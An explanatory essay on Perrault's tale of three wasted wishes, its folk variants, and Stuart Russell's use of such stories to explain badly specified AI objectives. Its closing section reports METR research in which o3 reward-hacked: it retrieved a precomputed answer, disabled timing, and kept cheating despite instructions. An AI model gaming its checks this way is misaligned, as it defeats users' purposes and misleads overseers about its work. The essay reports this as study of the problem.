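# The Ridiculous Wishes: Perrault's tale of three wasted wishes and its use as a parable of badly specified objectives

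## Perrault's poem and how its three wishes are lost

"Les Souhaits ridicules" ("The Ridiculous Wishes") is a comic tale in verse by Charles Perrault (1628–1703), the French writer best known for "Cinderella" and "Puss in Boots". The god Jupiter promises a poor woodcutter three wishes. The woodcutter idly asks for a black pudding, then in a quarrel wishes it onto the end of his wife's nose, and has to use the last wish to remove it. Writers on artificial intelligence tell similar stories, often with a genie instead of a god, because a machine can also follow its instructions exactly and produce a result that nobody wanted. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to point to the third wish, which is used to undo the first two. How well Perrault's poem fits this use depends on how each wish fails, and the three fail in rather different ways.

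Perrault was in his sixties when he wrote the poem, a member of the Académie française with twenty years of public service behind him. According to Andrew Lang, the Scottish folklorist who edited Perrault's *Popular Tales* in 1888, it came out in November 1693 in the *Mercure Galant*, a society paper. Perrault reprinted it twice in 1694 with his two other verse tales, "Griselidis" and "Peau d'Ane" ("Donkeyskin"). One reprint was in the *Recueil*, a miscellany that the bookseller Moetjens published at The Hague, and the other was a small volume containing only the three tales. Another edition followed in 1695 with a new preface. *Souhaites Ridicules* (Fischer, 2020), a University of Colorado catalogue record, describes a copy from that year in which the tale fills twelve pages. The copy is marked "fourth edition", presumably because the count starts from "Griselidis", which Perrault had published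 alone in 1691.

The woodcutter's tale is not among the eight prose tales in *Histoires ou contes du temps passé*, the 1697 collection that made Perrault famous, although many accounts say it first appeared there. The verse and prose tales were first published together in 1781, according to a book on Perrault from the French publisher Ellipses, and later collected editions have probably contributed to this mistake.

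Folklorists file the story under ATU 750A, the number for tales in which somebody receives magic wishes and uses them foolishly. ATU stands for Aarne, Thompson and Uther, who successively compiled and revised the standard catalogue of folktale plots. The numbers let readers find the same story in different countries under different titles. *Foolish Wishes* (Ashliman, 2002) prints Perrault's tale beside Swedish, Estonian, Hungarian and English ones. The granter (the god, fairy, spirit or genie that carries out the wish) changes from one tale to the next.

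The English text on Ashliman's page calls the couple Harry and Fanny. In French they are Blaise and Fanchon, and A. E. Johnson's 1921 translation of Perrault, *The Ludicrous Wishes*, keeps those names. Both translations turn the verse into prose and omit the opening dedication and closing moral, where Perrault speaks most directly about what he is doing.

### The poem from beginning to end

The French text, available in full on Project Gutenberg, opens with twenty lines addressed to a lady, "Mademoiselle de la C." Perrault warns her that his story is mad and not very gallant, since it is all about an *aune* of black pudding (the *aune*, or ell, was a cloth measure of about 1.2 metres). A *précieuse*, a refined lady who wants to hear only about affairs of the heart, would cry out in horror. But he tells Mademoiselle that she is a good storyteller herself and knows that the beauty of a tale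 depends much more on how it is told than on its subject.

The woodcutter is so tired of his life that he talks of going to rest on the banks of the Acheron, the river of the dead. He is in the wood, complaining that cruel Heaven has never granted him a single wish, when Jupiter appears with a thunderbolt in his hand. The terrified man throws himself on the ground and says he wants no wishes and no thunder, so they can call it even. Jupiter tells him not to be afraid. He has come to show the woodcutter how unjust his complaint is, and he promises to grant in full his first three wishes, on any subject. He advises the woodcutter to think carefully before making them, since his happiness now depends entirely on them, and then goes back up to heaven.

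Blaise takes the advice seriously and decides on the way home to do nothing rashly and to ask his wife. His bundle of wood has never felt lighter. Fanchon immediately thinks of many grand plans, but she also sees the need for care and suggests they sleep on it and make the first wish the next day. Blaise agrees. He sends her to draw some wine from behind the firewood, drinks, leans back in his chair before the fire, and remarks that with such good embers an ell of black pudding would be very welcome.

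A long pudding slides out of a corner of the chimney and winds across the floor towards Fanchon. She screams, works out what has happened, and calls her husband every name she can think of. She tells him he could have had an empire, gold, pearls, rubies, diamonds and fine clothes, yet he wished for pudding. Blaise admits that he has made an enormous mistake and says he will do better next time. She keeps scolding him, saying a man would have to be an ox to make such a wish. More than once he comes close to wishing under his breath that he were a widower, and Perrault confides that he could perhaps have done no better. Then Blaise curses the pudding aloud and wishes to God that it hung from the end of her nose, and it immediately does.

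Perrault writes that Fanchon was pretty and that the black pudding did not look good on her nose. Its one merit, he adds, was that it hung over her mouth and kept her from talking easily, "pour un Epoux merveilleux avantage" (a marvellous advantage for a husband).

Blaise now thinks of making himself a king to compensate for the disaster, but he realizes how miserable his queen would be on a throne with a nose longer than an ell. He lets her choose between becoming a great princess with the horrible nose and staying a woodcutter's wife with the nose she had before. Fanchon knows what a sceptre is worth and, as Perrault slyly puts it, that a woman who wears a crown always has a shapely nose. She would still rather keep her peasant's cap than be a queen and ugly. Blaise gets neither a throne nor money, and gladly uses his last wish to restore her nose.

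In the five-line moral, Perrault writes that people, who are wretched, blind, imprudent, restless and changeable, have no business making wishes, and that few of them can make good use of the gifts Heaven has given them.

### What goes wrong at each wish

Blaise, comfortable and a little hungry, wishes for a pudding and gets one of exactly the length he named. As a request, the wish succeeds, and its only bad consequence is the anger of his wife, Fanchon. He loses only what he could have wished for instead, which is why she reproaches him by listing other things he could have had.

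The wish also came too soon. The couple had not ignored Jupiter's warning, and their plan to think overnight and wish in the morning was sound. But they had agreed on it only between themselves. Jupiter's promise had been in force since he made it in the wood, and it covered the first three wishes, including any that Blaise let slip before he had finished thinking.

Blaise's slip is easier to understand in the French. He remarks that a pudding "viendroit bien à propos" (would come at just the right moment), as anyone might in front of a good fire, and his sentence contains no verb of wishing. Both English versions have him say "I wish", which makes him look more careless than he was.

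The curse has the opposite defect. "Plût à Dieu" ("would to God") makes it grammatically a wish, and Perrault even calls it a prayer, which Heaven hears immediately, but Blaise does not want what he asks for. He wants his wife to stop shouting, or he wants to say something wounding, and the desire passes almost as soon as he has spoken. When he sees the result, it "grandement le fâcha" (upset him greatly). In Johnson's translation, the husband finds that Fanchon can hardly talk and reflects that he has not wished too badly. In the poem, the narrator makes this joke, and Blaise shows no sign of sharing the satisfaction.

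Fanchon suffers for a wish she didn't make. She had no wishes of her own, and she had proposed waiting. The curse also uses up the second wish, and undoing it would take the third. When the pudding was only on the floor, the couple could still have wished for both an empire and a chest of rubies. Once it is on Fanchon's nose, they must choose between a crown and her face.

The last kind is the undoing wish, which is spent on reversing the effect of an earlier one. It is the only one of the three that anybody thinks about before making it. Blaise imagines the alternative in some detail, sees that his wife would suffer for it, and hands her the decision. (The summary in Fischer's record has him reach the conclusion by himself, which leaves out one of the few sensible things he does.) It is hard to call the outcome a mistake, because Fanchon knows what she is giving up and prefers her own nose.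 But the wish only restores something the couple already had that morning. They end where they began, except perhaps for a supper, since Perrault does not mention whether they ate the pudding.

Jupiter gives Blaise what he asks for, and has even told him to be careful. He never twists the words to defeat their purpose, as the spiteful genies of other stories do. When Blaise wishes for a pudding, he gets one, and when he wishes it onto the end of Fanchon's nose, it goes there. The couple waste their wishes because Jupiter counts any wish Blaise speaks aloud, even if he doesn't mean to use one of his three. Blaise nearly wishes to be a widower, but he never makes the wish, so Fanchon lives.

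The rule for what counts as a wish is not entirely clear. Just before he wishes the pudding onto Fanchon's nose, Blaise shouts "Peste soit du Boudin", a plague on the pudding. This is grammatically as much a wish as the one that follows, but it has no effect. Jupiter also promises to grant the wishes "que tu voudras former", that you will want to form, and one could argue that a remark about embers doesn't qualify. Nobody in the poem argues this. Fanchon treats the pudding as a wish as soon as she has recovered from her fright, and Blaise concedes that he chose badly. If Jupiter had asked whether Blaise intended this as one of the three, he would probably have kept both the pudding wish and the nose wish from being wasted.

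### Who the joke is on

Perrault's closing lines are about human beings in general, but critics have read the poem more narrowly, as a joke about peasants written to amuse people who were not peasants. The readers of *Mercure Galant* belonged to polite society, and the tale was well received in drawing rooms. In 1696 Mademoiselle L'Héritier, a relation of Perrault's, described a gathering where the guests praised "Les Souhaits" and the other verse tales. *Charles Perrault's paradox* (2007) argues that almost all his tales come from traditional folklore, that he altered them to suit an aristocratic audience, and that he was not interested in popular culture for its own sake.

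Much in the text supports the view that the couple waste the gift because they are the sort of people who would. The dedication invites a lady of taste to enjoy a low subject because a clever man is handling it, and Perrault makes the lowness funny by imagining a *précieuse* who shrieks at the word "boudin". The woodcutter lives under a roof of fern and, when offered anything in the world, thinks of sausage. His wife imagines an empire mainly as jewels and clothes.

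The line about crowned women and their noses is a joke about courtiers, who will admire any face with a crown above it, and it makes Fanchon look less foolish than they are. The five-line moral doesn't mention rank either. Perrault is probably still mocking peasants in the way he tells the story, even though the point he states is about people in general. This matters when the tale is used as a parable, because a reader who blames the failure on a stupid peasant has no reason to expect the same failure from himself.

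The narrator's jokes about Blaise's wife, Fanchon, are harder to explain away. He suggests that widowhood might have been Blaise's best wish, counts her silence as a gain, and attributes her decision to the desire to please, which he says overrides everything else. Fanchon behaves much more sensibly than his remarks suggest. Perrault shows a similar attitude in his 1695 preface, where he recommends "Griselidis" because its moral encourages women to put up with their husbands, however brutal.

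In the same preface, Perrault explains "Les Souhaits ridicules" himself, and his explanation supports the general reading. He compares the poem with an ancient fable in which Jupiter gives a farmer the power to make rain and fine weather as he pleases. The farmer harvested straw with no grain because he had never asked for the wind, cold and snow that the plants needed. Perrault writes that one story is serious and the other comic, but both teach that people do not know what is good for them and are happier guided by Providence than if everything went as they wished.

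The comparison is looser than he makes it sound. Blaise knows what a pudding would look like on a nose, and a moment's pause would have saved him. Even a long pause would not have helped the farmer, who got the weather he asked for but lost his crop to something he did not know he had left out.

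## How the wishes go wrong in other versions

The weaver in the *Panchatantra*, a collection of Sanskrit fables that existed by about AD 550, takes much more care over his wish than Blaise does, but the wish still gets him killed. He goes out to cut wood for his broken loom, and a spirit who lives in a tree offers him anything he likes if he leaves the tree standing. He asks for time to seek advice. His friend the barber recommends a kingdom. His wife thinks kings lead anxious lives. She suggests a second head and another pair of arms, so that he can weave two cloths at once, one in front of him and one behind, and sell the extra one to pay for more than necessities. The weaver asks for the head and arms and walks home rejoicing, but the people there take him for a demon and beat him to death with sticks and stones.

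The German scholar Ulrich Marzolph reports in *The ‘Seven Sages’ in Comparative Folk Narrative Research* (2023) that folklorists have several hundred written and oral texts of the three-wishes story. In the best-known versions, wishes go wrong in four ways: somebody says one without meaning it as a wish, says one in anger, gets an effect nobody foresaw, or asks for a correction that goes too far. Many stories combine two of these.

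### Remarks and curses

Most of the sausage tales lose their first wish much as Perrault's does, over supper. In a Swedish one, which Ashliman prints along with the Estonian, Hungarian and English tales, an old woman lends a grand lady her brewing pan and gets three wishes in return. She decides to wait for her husband before using them, and passes the time imagining a big farm and a box full of money. Then she remembers that there is nothing for his supper except sour milk and hard crusts, and sighs that she wishes she had the fine sausage she has just seen at the neighbour's. It lands on her table. (The narrator doesn't mention what the neighbours ate that night.)

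The woodman in an English tale that Thomas Sternberg published in 1851 is even less to blame. A fairy has promised to grant his next three wishes for sparing an oak, but by evening he has forgotten the encounter, possibly because the fairy made him forget. When he wishes aloud for some hog's pudding, he doesn't know the wish will be granted.

In the Estonian tale, a couple wastes a wish despite having three days to think. Jupiter's promise took effect before Blaise and Fanchon could talk it over, but the stranger tells the quarrelsome Loppi and Lappi that in three days they may speak three wishes aloud, and that until then they should keep the peace and decide what they want. They treat each other kindly and spend most of each day sitting in the corner thinking. On the third day Loppi goes to a neighbour for sausage water to cook his cabbage in, because he feels that they will think better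 on full stomachs. They are eating the soup when the time comes, and Lappi remarks contentedly that it would taste even better with a sausage. The wishes are now in force, so this ordinary remark counts as one.

The Hungarian wife is a different case. Her husband comes home and says he pulled a fairy's carriage out of the mud, and that the fairy will grant three wishes if his wife makes them. She thinks the fairy has fooled him. He tells her to try, so she asks for some sausage, and a frying pan comes down the chimney holding a sausage long enough to fence in the garden. She meant this as a wish, although she didn't expect it to work, and it was not a bad choice for a low-stakes test. They are both delighted and agree to choose the other two wishes more cleverly.

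The second wish in all these tales is a curse. In the Swedish, Estonian and English versions, the food ends up on the nose of whoever wasted a wish on it, who is the wife in the first two and the husband in the third. In Perrault's version, the one who complains gets it. (Marzolph's summary of Perrault has the wife put it on her husband, as she does in the English tale.) In the Hungarian version, the husband upsets the frying pan while lighting his pipe. His wife, trying to snatch the sausage out of the fire, shouts that she wishes it would grow on to his nose, and he ends up with it hanging down to his toes.

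The granters are lax about who is speaking. The English fairy promises the wishes to the woodman, but his wife's curse uses up one of them. The granters are also selective about what they carry out. Loppi shouts that the Evil One should grab his wife and stick the sausage onto her nose, but only the part about the sausage comes true.

In versions without a sausage, the husband still wastes a wish in anger. The oldest text that Marzolph describes is by Ibn Qutayba, a ninth-century Arabic author. A pious man's wife wishes for supreme beauty, her angry husband wishes for her to become a pig, and they have to use the third wish to turn her back. Andrew Lang cites a French example from the early 1500s, by Philippe de Vigneulles, in the notes to his edition of Perrault. A wife asks God for a new leg for her cooking pot, and her husband wishes the leg into her belly and then has to wish it out again.

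In "Rich and Poor", number 87 in the Grimms' collection, only one of the two wishers loses his temper. In Lang's summary, a poor man takes in the Lord as a guest and receives three wishes. He asks for eternal happiness, for health and daily bread, and for a new house. A rich man who had turned the Lord away gets a second chance and three wishes of his own. He wishes his horse dead, wishes the saddle onto his wife's back, and uses the last wish to get it off her.

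In the Grimms' tale, wishing well depends on character. But the poor man also does well because God is granting his wishes. He asks for "eternal happiness," which is about as vague as a wish can be, and he can leave the details to God.

### Careful wishes that still go wrong

The weaver consults two people and does not wish carelessly or in anger. His wife reasons soundly about the cloth, but neither adviser considers how the neighbours will react to a man with two heads. The farmer in Perrault's preface makes a similar mistake when he doesn't think to ask for wind and snow. According to Lang, the barber draws the moral that no man should take a woman's advice. Lang remarks that some moralists might have praised the wife for her lack of ambition.

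In a La Fontaine fable that Lang also summarizes, a household spirit has to leave a couple and offers them three wishes as a parting gift. They first wish for wealth, as Fanchon would have liked to, but find it a burden. They use the second wish to get their modest life back and the third to ask for wisdom. The fable gives some reason to doubt that wealth would have made Fanchon happy.

A much older fable, by the Roman writer Phaedrus, shows how a wish can go wrong through its wording. The folklorist Joseph Jacobs retells it in a note to *The Three Wishes*, the English tale he published in 1894. The god Mercury grants two women a wish each. One asks to see her baby when it has a beard, and the baby grows one. She presumably wanted to see her son as a grown man, but she named only one sign of it. The other woman asks for anything useful in her profession to follow her when she touches it.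 She lifts a hand to wipe her eyes, and her nose comes along with it.

The medieval poet Marie de France tells of a peasant who catches a *folet*, a kind of goblin, and gets three wishes for not showing it to anyone. He gives two of them to his wife. They use none for a long time, until one day they are eating a chine of mutton and she can't get at the marrow. She wishes that her husband had a beak as long as a woodcock's. She wants a tool to reach the marrow and doesn't consider that it will be part of her husband's face. He wishes the beak away and his own face back. Lang, who cites an 1820 edition, has the husband give his wife a beak in revenge, so Lang's text may have been different.

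Only the version in the *Book of Sindibad*, a Middle Eastern story collection also called the *Seven Sages*, and the *1001 Nights* clearly has a wish that overcorrects the one before it. In the *1001 Nights* text that Ashliman prints, a husband has three prayers to use and asks his wife's advice. She suggests a larger penis. It grows so large that he can neither sit nor stand, and she tells him to pray for it to become smaller. He instead asks God to rid him of it, and his penis disappears altogether. At her suggestion, he uses the third prayer to restore his original body.

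The narrator blames "the lack of wit in the woman". Her first suggestion is bad, but her proposed correction is fine, and her husband changes the wording. According to Lang, the wife in the Hebrew version explains that she didn't suggest money because a rich husband might have tired of her and left.

The wording of the last wish matters in the sausage tales too, though less painfully. The Swedish husband wishes that his wife "was rid of that sausage", and it vanishes, so they lose their supper. The Hungarian husband has to persuade his wife to wish the sausage back into the pan, and then they eat it. In Jacobs's English tale the husband wishes only for the pudding to come off his nose, and luckily it lands in a dish. Sternberg's earlier version does not mention anyone eating it. Alfred Nutt rewrote Sternberg's version for Jacobs and added, from other variants, the wife's remark that her husband's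 new nose "'Tisn't so very unsightly".

### Does the third wish always undo the first two?

| Version | Granter | Who speaks | What goes wrong | What the last wish does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Panchatantra* | Tree spirit | Husband, once | Neighbours kill him as a demon | There is only one wish |
| *1001 Nights* | God | Husband, three times | Enlargement, then total loss | Restores his original body |
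| Marie de France | Goblin | Wife, then husband | Husband grows a beak | The second removes the beak; nobody uses the third |
| Grimm 87 (rich man) | The Lord | Rich man, three times | Horse dies, saddle lands on wife | Removes the saddle |
| La Fontaine | Household spirit | The couple | Riches become a burden | Brings wisdom |
| Swedish | Grand lady | Wife, husband, husband | Sausage on wife's nose | Sausage vanishes |
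| Estonian | Woman with powers from God | Wife, husband, wife | Sausage on wife's nose | Sausage vanishes |
| Hungarian | Fairy | Wife, three times | Sausage on husband's nose | Sausage returns to the pan |
| English | Tree fairy | Husband, wife, husband | Pudding on husband's nose | Pudding comes off |

Stuart Russell's claim that the third wish in these stories always undoes the first two fits the Middle Eastern versions best. In the *1001 Nights*, the last prayer gives the husband back his original body, and in Ibn Qutayba's version the wife returns to her original form after being a beauty and a pig. Marzolph treats this restoration as part of a structure shared by most versions.

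In the sausage tales, the couple use their last wish only to undo the curse. The Hungarian couple and Jacobs's English couple keep the sausage from their first wish. In the Swedish and Estonian tales, the sausage also disappears, leaving the couple where they started, although they didn't wish for that. The Grimms' rich man frees his wife from the saddle, but his horse remains dead.

In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), the best-known modern wish story, the last wish also undoes only part of the harm. A couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation when their son dies in an accident at work. At the mother's insistence, they wish him alive again. The father realizes what condition his son must be in and uses the last wish to send away whatever is knocking at the door. That cancels the second wish, but the son is still dead because of the first.

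In several versions the third wish doesn't undo anything. La Fontaine's couple have already used their second wish to get rid of their riches, and Marie's couple never use their third. In a story that Walter Winfrey told in Michigan, which Marzolph quotes, a cowboy gets the muscles of the boxer Joe Louis and the face of the film star Clark Gable. He also asked to be like the stallion he was riding, and discovers the next morning that he was riding a mare. The weaver has only one wish and dies before he could have used another. A fourteenth-century French version in Lang's notes has four wishes, and nobody ends up better off.

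When characters in these stories use a wish to undo damage, they usually try to reverse whatever went wrong most recently. Whether this also undoes the earlier damage depends on the story.

### Where the story came from

Jacobs had "little doubt" that all the versions originally came from India. He argued that they are variations on a single idea, one so absurdly incongruous that people are unlikely to have invented it more than once. He thought the case for Indian descent was strongest for comic tales of this sort. The French medievalist Joseph Bédier denied the Indian origin in *Les Fabliaux*, his book on medieval comic tales in verse. Jacobs mentions the denial with an impatient "as usual" but doesn't give Bédier's reasons.

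Lang argued that anyone who believes in powerful beings that answer requests might imagine a person wasting one, and that the habit of prayer already contains the germ of the story. He also saw nothing particularly Indian about the weaver. He would have taken a version from remote peoples in Africa or America as a sign that the tale was "universally human", but he knew of none. He thought it practically impossible to settle the question.

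The disagreement depends largely on what the versions are supposed to share. If they share only the wasted wish, Lang's explanation seems sufficient. The weaver has a single wish, and nobody repairs the damage, so his story has little else in common with the one about a man whose third prayer restores his body. Phaedrus wrote about five centuries before the date by which the *Panchatantra* certainly existed, which is also a problem for Jacobs. Jacobs answered that the Roman fable had come from India too, which requires a still older Indian version.

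More specific resemblances would be better evidence for him, and there is at least one. Both the Indian weaver and Sternberg's English woodman are about to cut down a tree when a spirit begs them to spare it and offers a reward. Perrault's version has no such scene, so the English tale cannot have taken it from there. But many peoples have believed in tree spirits, and one shared opening is weak evidence when the tales differ in so many other ways.

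Marzolph sets aside the question of an Indian origin and traces only the transmission that the texts can support. Competing versions already existed in Arabic in the ninth century, and the sexual one appears in a twelfth-century Persian *Sindibad*. He regards Perrault's sausage as a polite substitute for the body part in the older story. He finds that many of the tales collected in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries show Perrault's influence, which a children's book published by Madame Leprince de Beaumont in 1756–57 helped spread. If he is right, the sausage tales agree partly because people had read or heard the same French story, so the tales cannot all count as independent evidence of how wishes usually go wrong.

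## Stuart Russell's third wish and the incomplete objective

Since at least 2014, Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley and co-author of the leading AI textbook, has used wish stories to explain the problem of badly chosen objectives. Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment for the website Edge, compares the problem to the stories of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in all of which, he wrote, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

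The line about the third wish appears the following year in Boing Boing's *The (real) hard problem of AI*, an August 2015 blog post that uses it to summarize one of Russell's lectures, although the wording could be the blogger's. Russell certainly uses the line himself in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, part of which appeared as AI Podcast's *The Control Problem of Super-Intelligent AI*. He says that nearly every culture has a story like this, and that the genie's third wish is always to undo the first two "because I messed up". By September 2020 he had shortened the joke to one line on a slide for his Vienna talk *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence* that read "Third wish = please undo first two wishes".

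Russell was not the first to make this observation about third wishes. According to TV Tropes, the witch Granny Weatherwax makes it in Terry Pratchett's 2004 novel *A Hat Full of Sky*. Elsewhere Russell uses the story of Midas. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) calls the problem of badly specified objectives "the King Midas problem", in a passage that Goodreads' *Human Compatible Quotes* reproduces. He told the story again in the first of his 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC, along with that of the sorcerer's apprentice, according to Tomorrow's Company's *Guilty* (2021). Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* reports that in January 2026 he told an audience in Munich that his 1994 textbook had missed the King Midas problem. He doesn't mention Perrault or the sausage from Perrault's tale in any of these remarks.

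The Vienna slide puts the third wish under a description of what Russell calls the standard model, in which people build a machine that optimizes a fixed objective and then supply the objective from outside. Statisticians, control engineers and economists work in much the same way. Russell objects that nobody can state the objective completely and correctly. He told Fridman that this might be possible in theory, but that people are extremely unlikely to do it in advance for everything humanity cares about. The wisher in the joke learns what was wrong with the first two wishes only after the genie has granted them.

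### What happens to the things left out

The Edge comment states the claim in technical terms. A system optimizing an objective that depends on only k of a situation's n variables will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. The objective does not include those variables, so the system will change them by any amount for even a tiny gain in the ones it does include. If somebody cares about one of the omitted variables, the result may be very bad.

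In a made-up example, a woman has ten units of some resource to divide between x and y, and the result is worth √x + √y to her. She starts with 2 units of x and 8 of y, worth 4.24, and tells a machine to maximize x. The machine moves units from y to x, and at 5 and 5 the value reaches 4.47, the highest possible. But x can still increase, so the machine continues. At 8 and 2 the value is back to 4.24, and at 10 and 0 it is only 3.16.

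Her instruction was sensible when she gave it, because a little more x was then worth twice as much to her as the same amount of y. A weaker machine that stopped halfway would have left her better off. Russell makes this point in Vienna ("The better the AI, the worse the outcome!") about social media systems that maximize clicks. These systems can get more clicks partly by changing people so that they are easier to predict.

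Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result of this kind. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but she gives a robot an objective that covers only J of them. All the attributes draw on limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot raises its score on this objective as close to the maximum as it can, or without limit if there is no maximum.

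Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute left out of the objective ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes. This is why y ends at zero in the ten-unit example.

A floor might be tolerable, so the second theorem gives the conditions for disaster. It requires a world in which a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of utility u, the feasible states worth at least u must form a compact set (here, closed and bounded). Then, for any incomplete objective and any level of utility, however low, the robot eventually drives the person down to that level, provided that some omitted attribute has a low enough floor. The condition is also necessary, since without it at least some incomplete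 objectives are not guaranteed to cause this harm.

Diminishing returns, together with some technical assumptions about how utilities and costs add up, are one way to meet the condition. The ten-unit example has diminishing returns, since the first unit of x adds 1 to the value and the tenth adds only 0.16. But it lacks the low floor, because y cannot go below zero and the value therefore stops falling at 3.16. With logarithms in place of the square roots, the value would fall without limit as y approached zero.

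These are strong assumptions. Many things people care about don't compete for resources, and few real systems fully optimize anything. The theorem also doesn't predict when the disaster will happen. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a content recommender whose designers include advertising revenue and engagement quality in its objective but leave out diversity and community well-being. Overall utility rises at first, then levels off and falls quickly, so someone who checked the results early would have thought the objective was good.

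They also offer two repairs. The robot could hold everything outside its objective constant, so that any gain in its score is a real gain. This is safe, but in the ten-unit example it would stop the robot from doing anything, since every extra unit of x comes out of y. Or the person could keep changing the objective as her needs change, for example by telling the robot to stop at 5 and 5. This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources, change the world faster than she can react, or interfere when she gives it a new objective.

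An objective can also go wrong without leaving anything out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a system that gets a large reward for reaching its real goal, but then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the designers also give a reward one-twentieth as large for an intermediate step, the system earns the most by staying at that step forever. Midas may have made a similar mistake when he asked for gold, which is mostly useful for what it buys.

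### Whether the woodcutter's wishes fit

The pudding wish shows very little of this. Jupiter delivers one pudding and stops, whereas a machine set to maximize pudding would have filled the cottage. The roof, the firewood and Fanchon, which Blaise left out of his request, are all as they were. His mistake was choosing the pudding, since even a perfect description of it would still have lost him the empire he could have wished for.

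Better drafting would not have prevented the harm in the nose wish either, because Blaise asked for exactly that harm. It was not a side effect of something he forgot to mention. His objective is certainly misspecified, since it does not reflect what he wants, but an objective that includes only k of n variables is a poor description of a wish he shouted at his wife.

Midas fits much better, because a loaf that turns to gold can no longer be eaten. Each thing he touches gains in the one respect he named and loses in others. Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies* points out that the gods did not cheat him. He could not list in advance all the restrictions his wish needed, and neither can anyone who gives a task to an AI agent. The weaver with two heads also fits reasonably well, because he and his wife planned for more cloth but did not consider the neighbours.

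The farmer in Perrault's 1695 preface, who chose his own weather but left out the wind, is a better example of an incomplete objective than *The Ridiculous Wishes*. But nobody in that fable is optimizing anything, and the harm comes simply from the lack of wind.

### A granter that treats the wish as evidence

Russell's remedy is to change the machine's objective. *Human Compatible* sets out three principles, as Quanta Magazine explained in January 2020: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them from what people do. In *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016), Russell says that a request is evidence of what somebody really wants but "not ground truth".

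Russell and his colleagues express this as a game between a person and a robot, called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the behaviour that maximises a given reward, while inverse reinforcement learning infers from a person's behaviour what reward they seem to be pursuing. In the cooperative version, the robot's reward is the person's satisfaction, but only the person knows what satisfies them. The robot therefore has a reason to watch, ask questions and accept correction. If it sees the person make coffee every morning, it can learn to make coffee for them without learning to seek coffee for itself.

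If Midas asked Russell's robot to turn everything to gold, it would reply, "Are you sure? Including your food, drink, and relatives?" It would then suggest something safer, such as letting Midas turn a thing to gold by pointing at it and saying a magic word.

When Blaise wishes for the pudding, such a granter would have more evidence than his remark about the embers. The couple had agreed to wait until morning, so Blaise is much more likely to be hungry than to have decided to use a wish on sausage. The granter asks him, because a wrong guess would waste a wish and a question would delay his supper by only a few seconds. If Blaise says yes, he gets the pudding, and he and Fanchon can settle any disagreement themselves. BBC Radio 4's *AI*, a summary of the fourth Reith Lecture, mentions menus as an everyday parallel to Russell's idea. A menu might have helped here too, since Jupiter had offered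 wishes on any subject.

The wish about Fanchon's nose is harder to handle. The granter should notice that Blaise is in a rage, and that a few hours earlier he hurried home to ask her advice. It should probably do nothing until he calms down. But if it tries to infer what he wants from his behaviour during the quarrel, it will most likely conclude that he wants Fanchon to be quiet, and it could then try to help by silencing her without touching her nose. Russell acknowledged the general difficulty when he told Quanta Magazine that people behave so irrationally that their underlying preferences could be very hard to reconstruct. He regards changes in people's preferences as a second major challenge, and suggests that machines might also learn "meta-preferences" about how people are willing to have their preferences change. For example, when calm, Blaise would presumably not want to make his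 wishes while angry.

Whose preferences count also matters. The basic game has one human player, and Russell's Vienna slides list "many humans" among the extensions still to be worked out, with connections to moral philosophy and economics. If Fanchon's preferences count, the granter can refuse the nose wish without having to interpret her husband's mood.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had already suggested in 1984 that someone with three wishes who was unsure what they wanted might start with "Tell me, please, what is it that I want the most!" That would have left Blaise with two wishes and a much better idea of how to use them. But Minsky described this wish as a temptation, and was warning about people who build powerful machines partly to avoid the effort of clarifying their own desires. He thought it was a mistake to think people have definite wishes that are merely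 hard to express, because human goals are themselves ambiguous.

If he was right, the genie might have nothing definite to report. Fanchon dreams of an empire in the afternoon and turns down a crown that night, once she knows it comes with an ell of pudding on her face. She may have had no view about that trade until it was offered. Russell's granter doesn't need a complete answer before it starts, and asking doesn't use up a wish. It can still go wrong with a couple like La Fontaine's, who came to regret their riches but would have said yes if a granter had first asked whether they were sure.

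### Understanding a wish and acting on it

In 2016, Conn imagined a household robot of the late 2020s whose owner asks for a high-protein dinner when there is no meat in the house. The robot cooks the cat because it doesn't understand that a cat's sentimental value exceeds its nutritional value. Any good language model now understands this. It can also explain what was wrong with Midas's wish, and would probably mention his daughter unprompted. One could reasonably object that the genie stories describe an old kind of machine, one that had no information beyond its instructions.

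This is a good objection to Conn's cat, but it is weaker against Perrault's tale. Jupiter is a god and has just talked with Blaise about his happiness, so he is unlikely to think that Blaise wants a sausage attached to his wife. He grants the wish anyway, and Perrault never suggests that he misunderstands it.

Language models have behaved similarly. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of OpenAI's o3 on programming and research tasks. In one, METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3 wrote code that searched the surrounding software for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already calculated, and returned it. The code also disabled part of the timing, so the program seemed to run almost infinitely fast. This is specification gaming, which METR calls reward hacking, because the code met the stated measure in a way that defeated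 its purpose.

METR then asked o3 whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks where it had cheated, it reliably answered "yes", so it didn't always recognize the problem. On one task, adding instructions to solve it in the intended way or not to cheat made almost no difference. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts.

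How often the model cheated varied widely between tasks. METR found cheating in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, though it may have missed some, and in every run on one task from another set. In the second set, the model could see the whole scoring function, which may have suggested cheating and made it easier.

METR's explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever strategies score well, which can include cheating. On this account, the developers make one wish when they decide what training will reward, and the user makes another by typing a request. A model can interpret the user's request very well and still act on habits it acquired from the developers' wish. Russell's remedy aims to close this gap by making human preferences the machine's objective, rather than just information it has, but it does not include a way to ensure that training produces such a machine.

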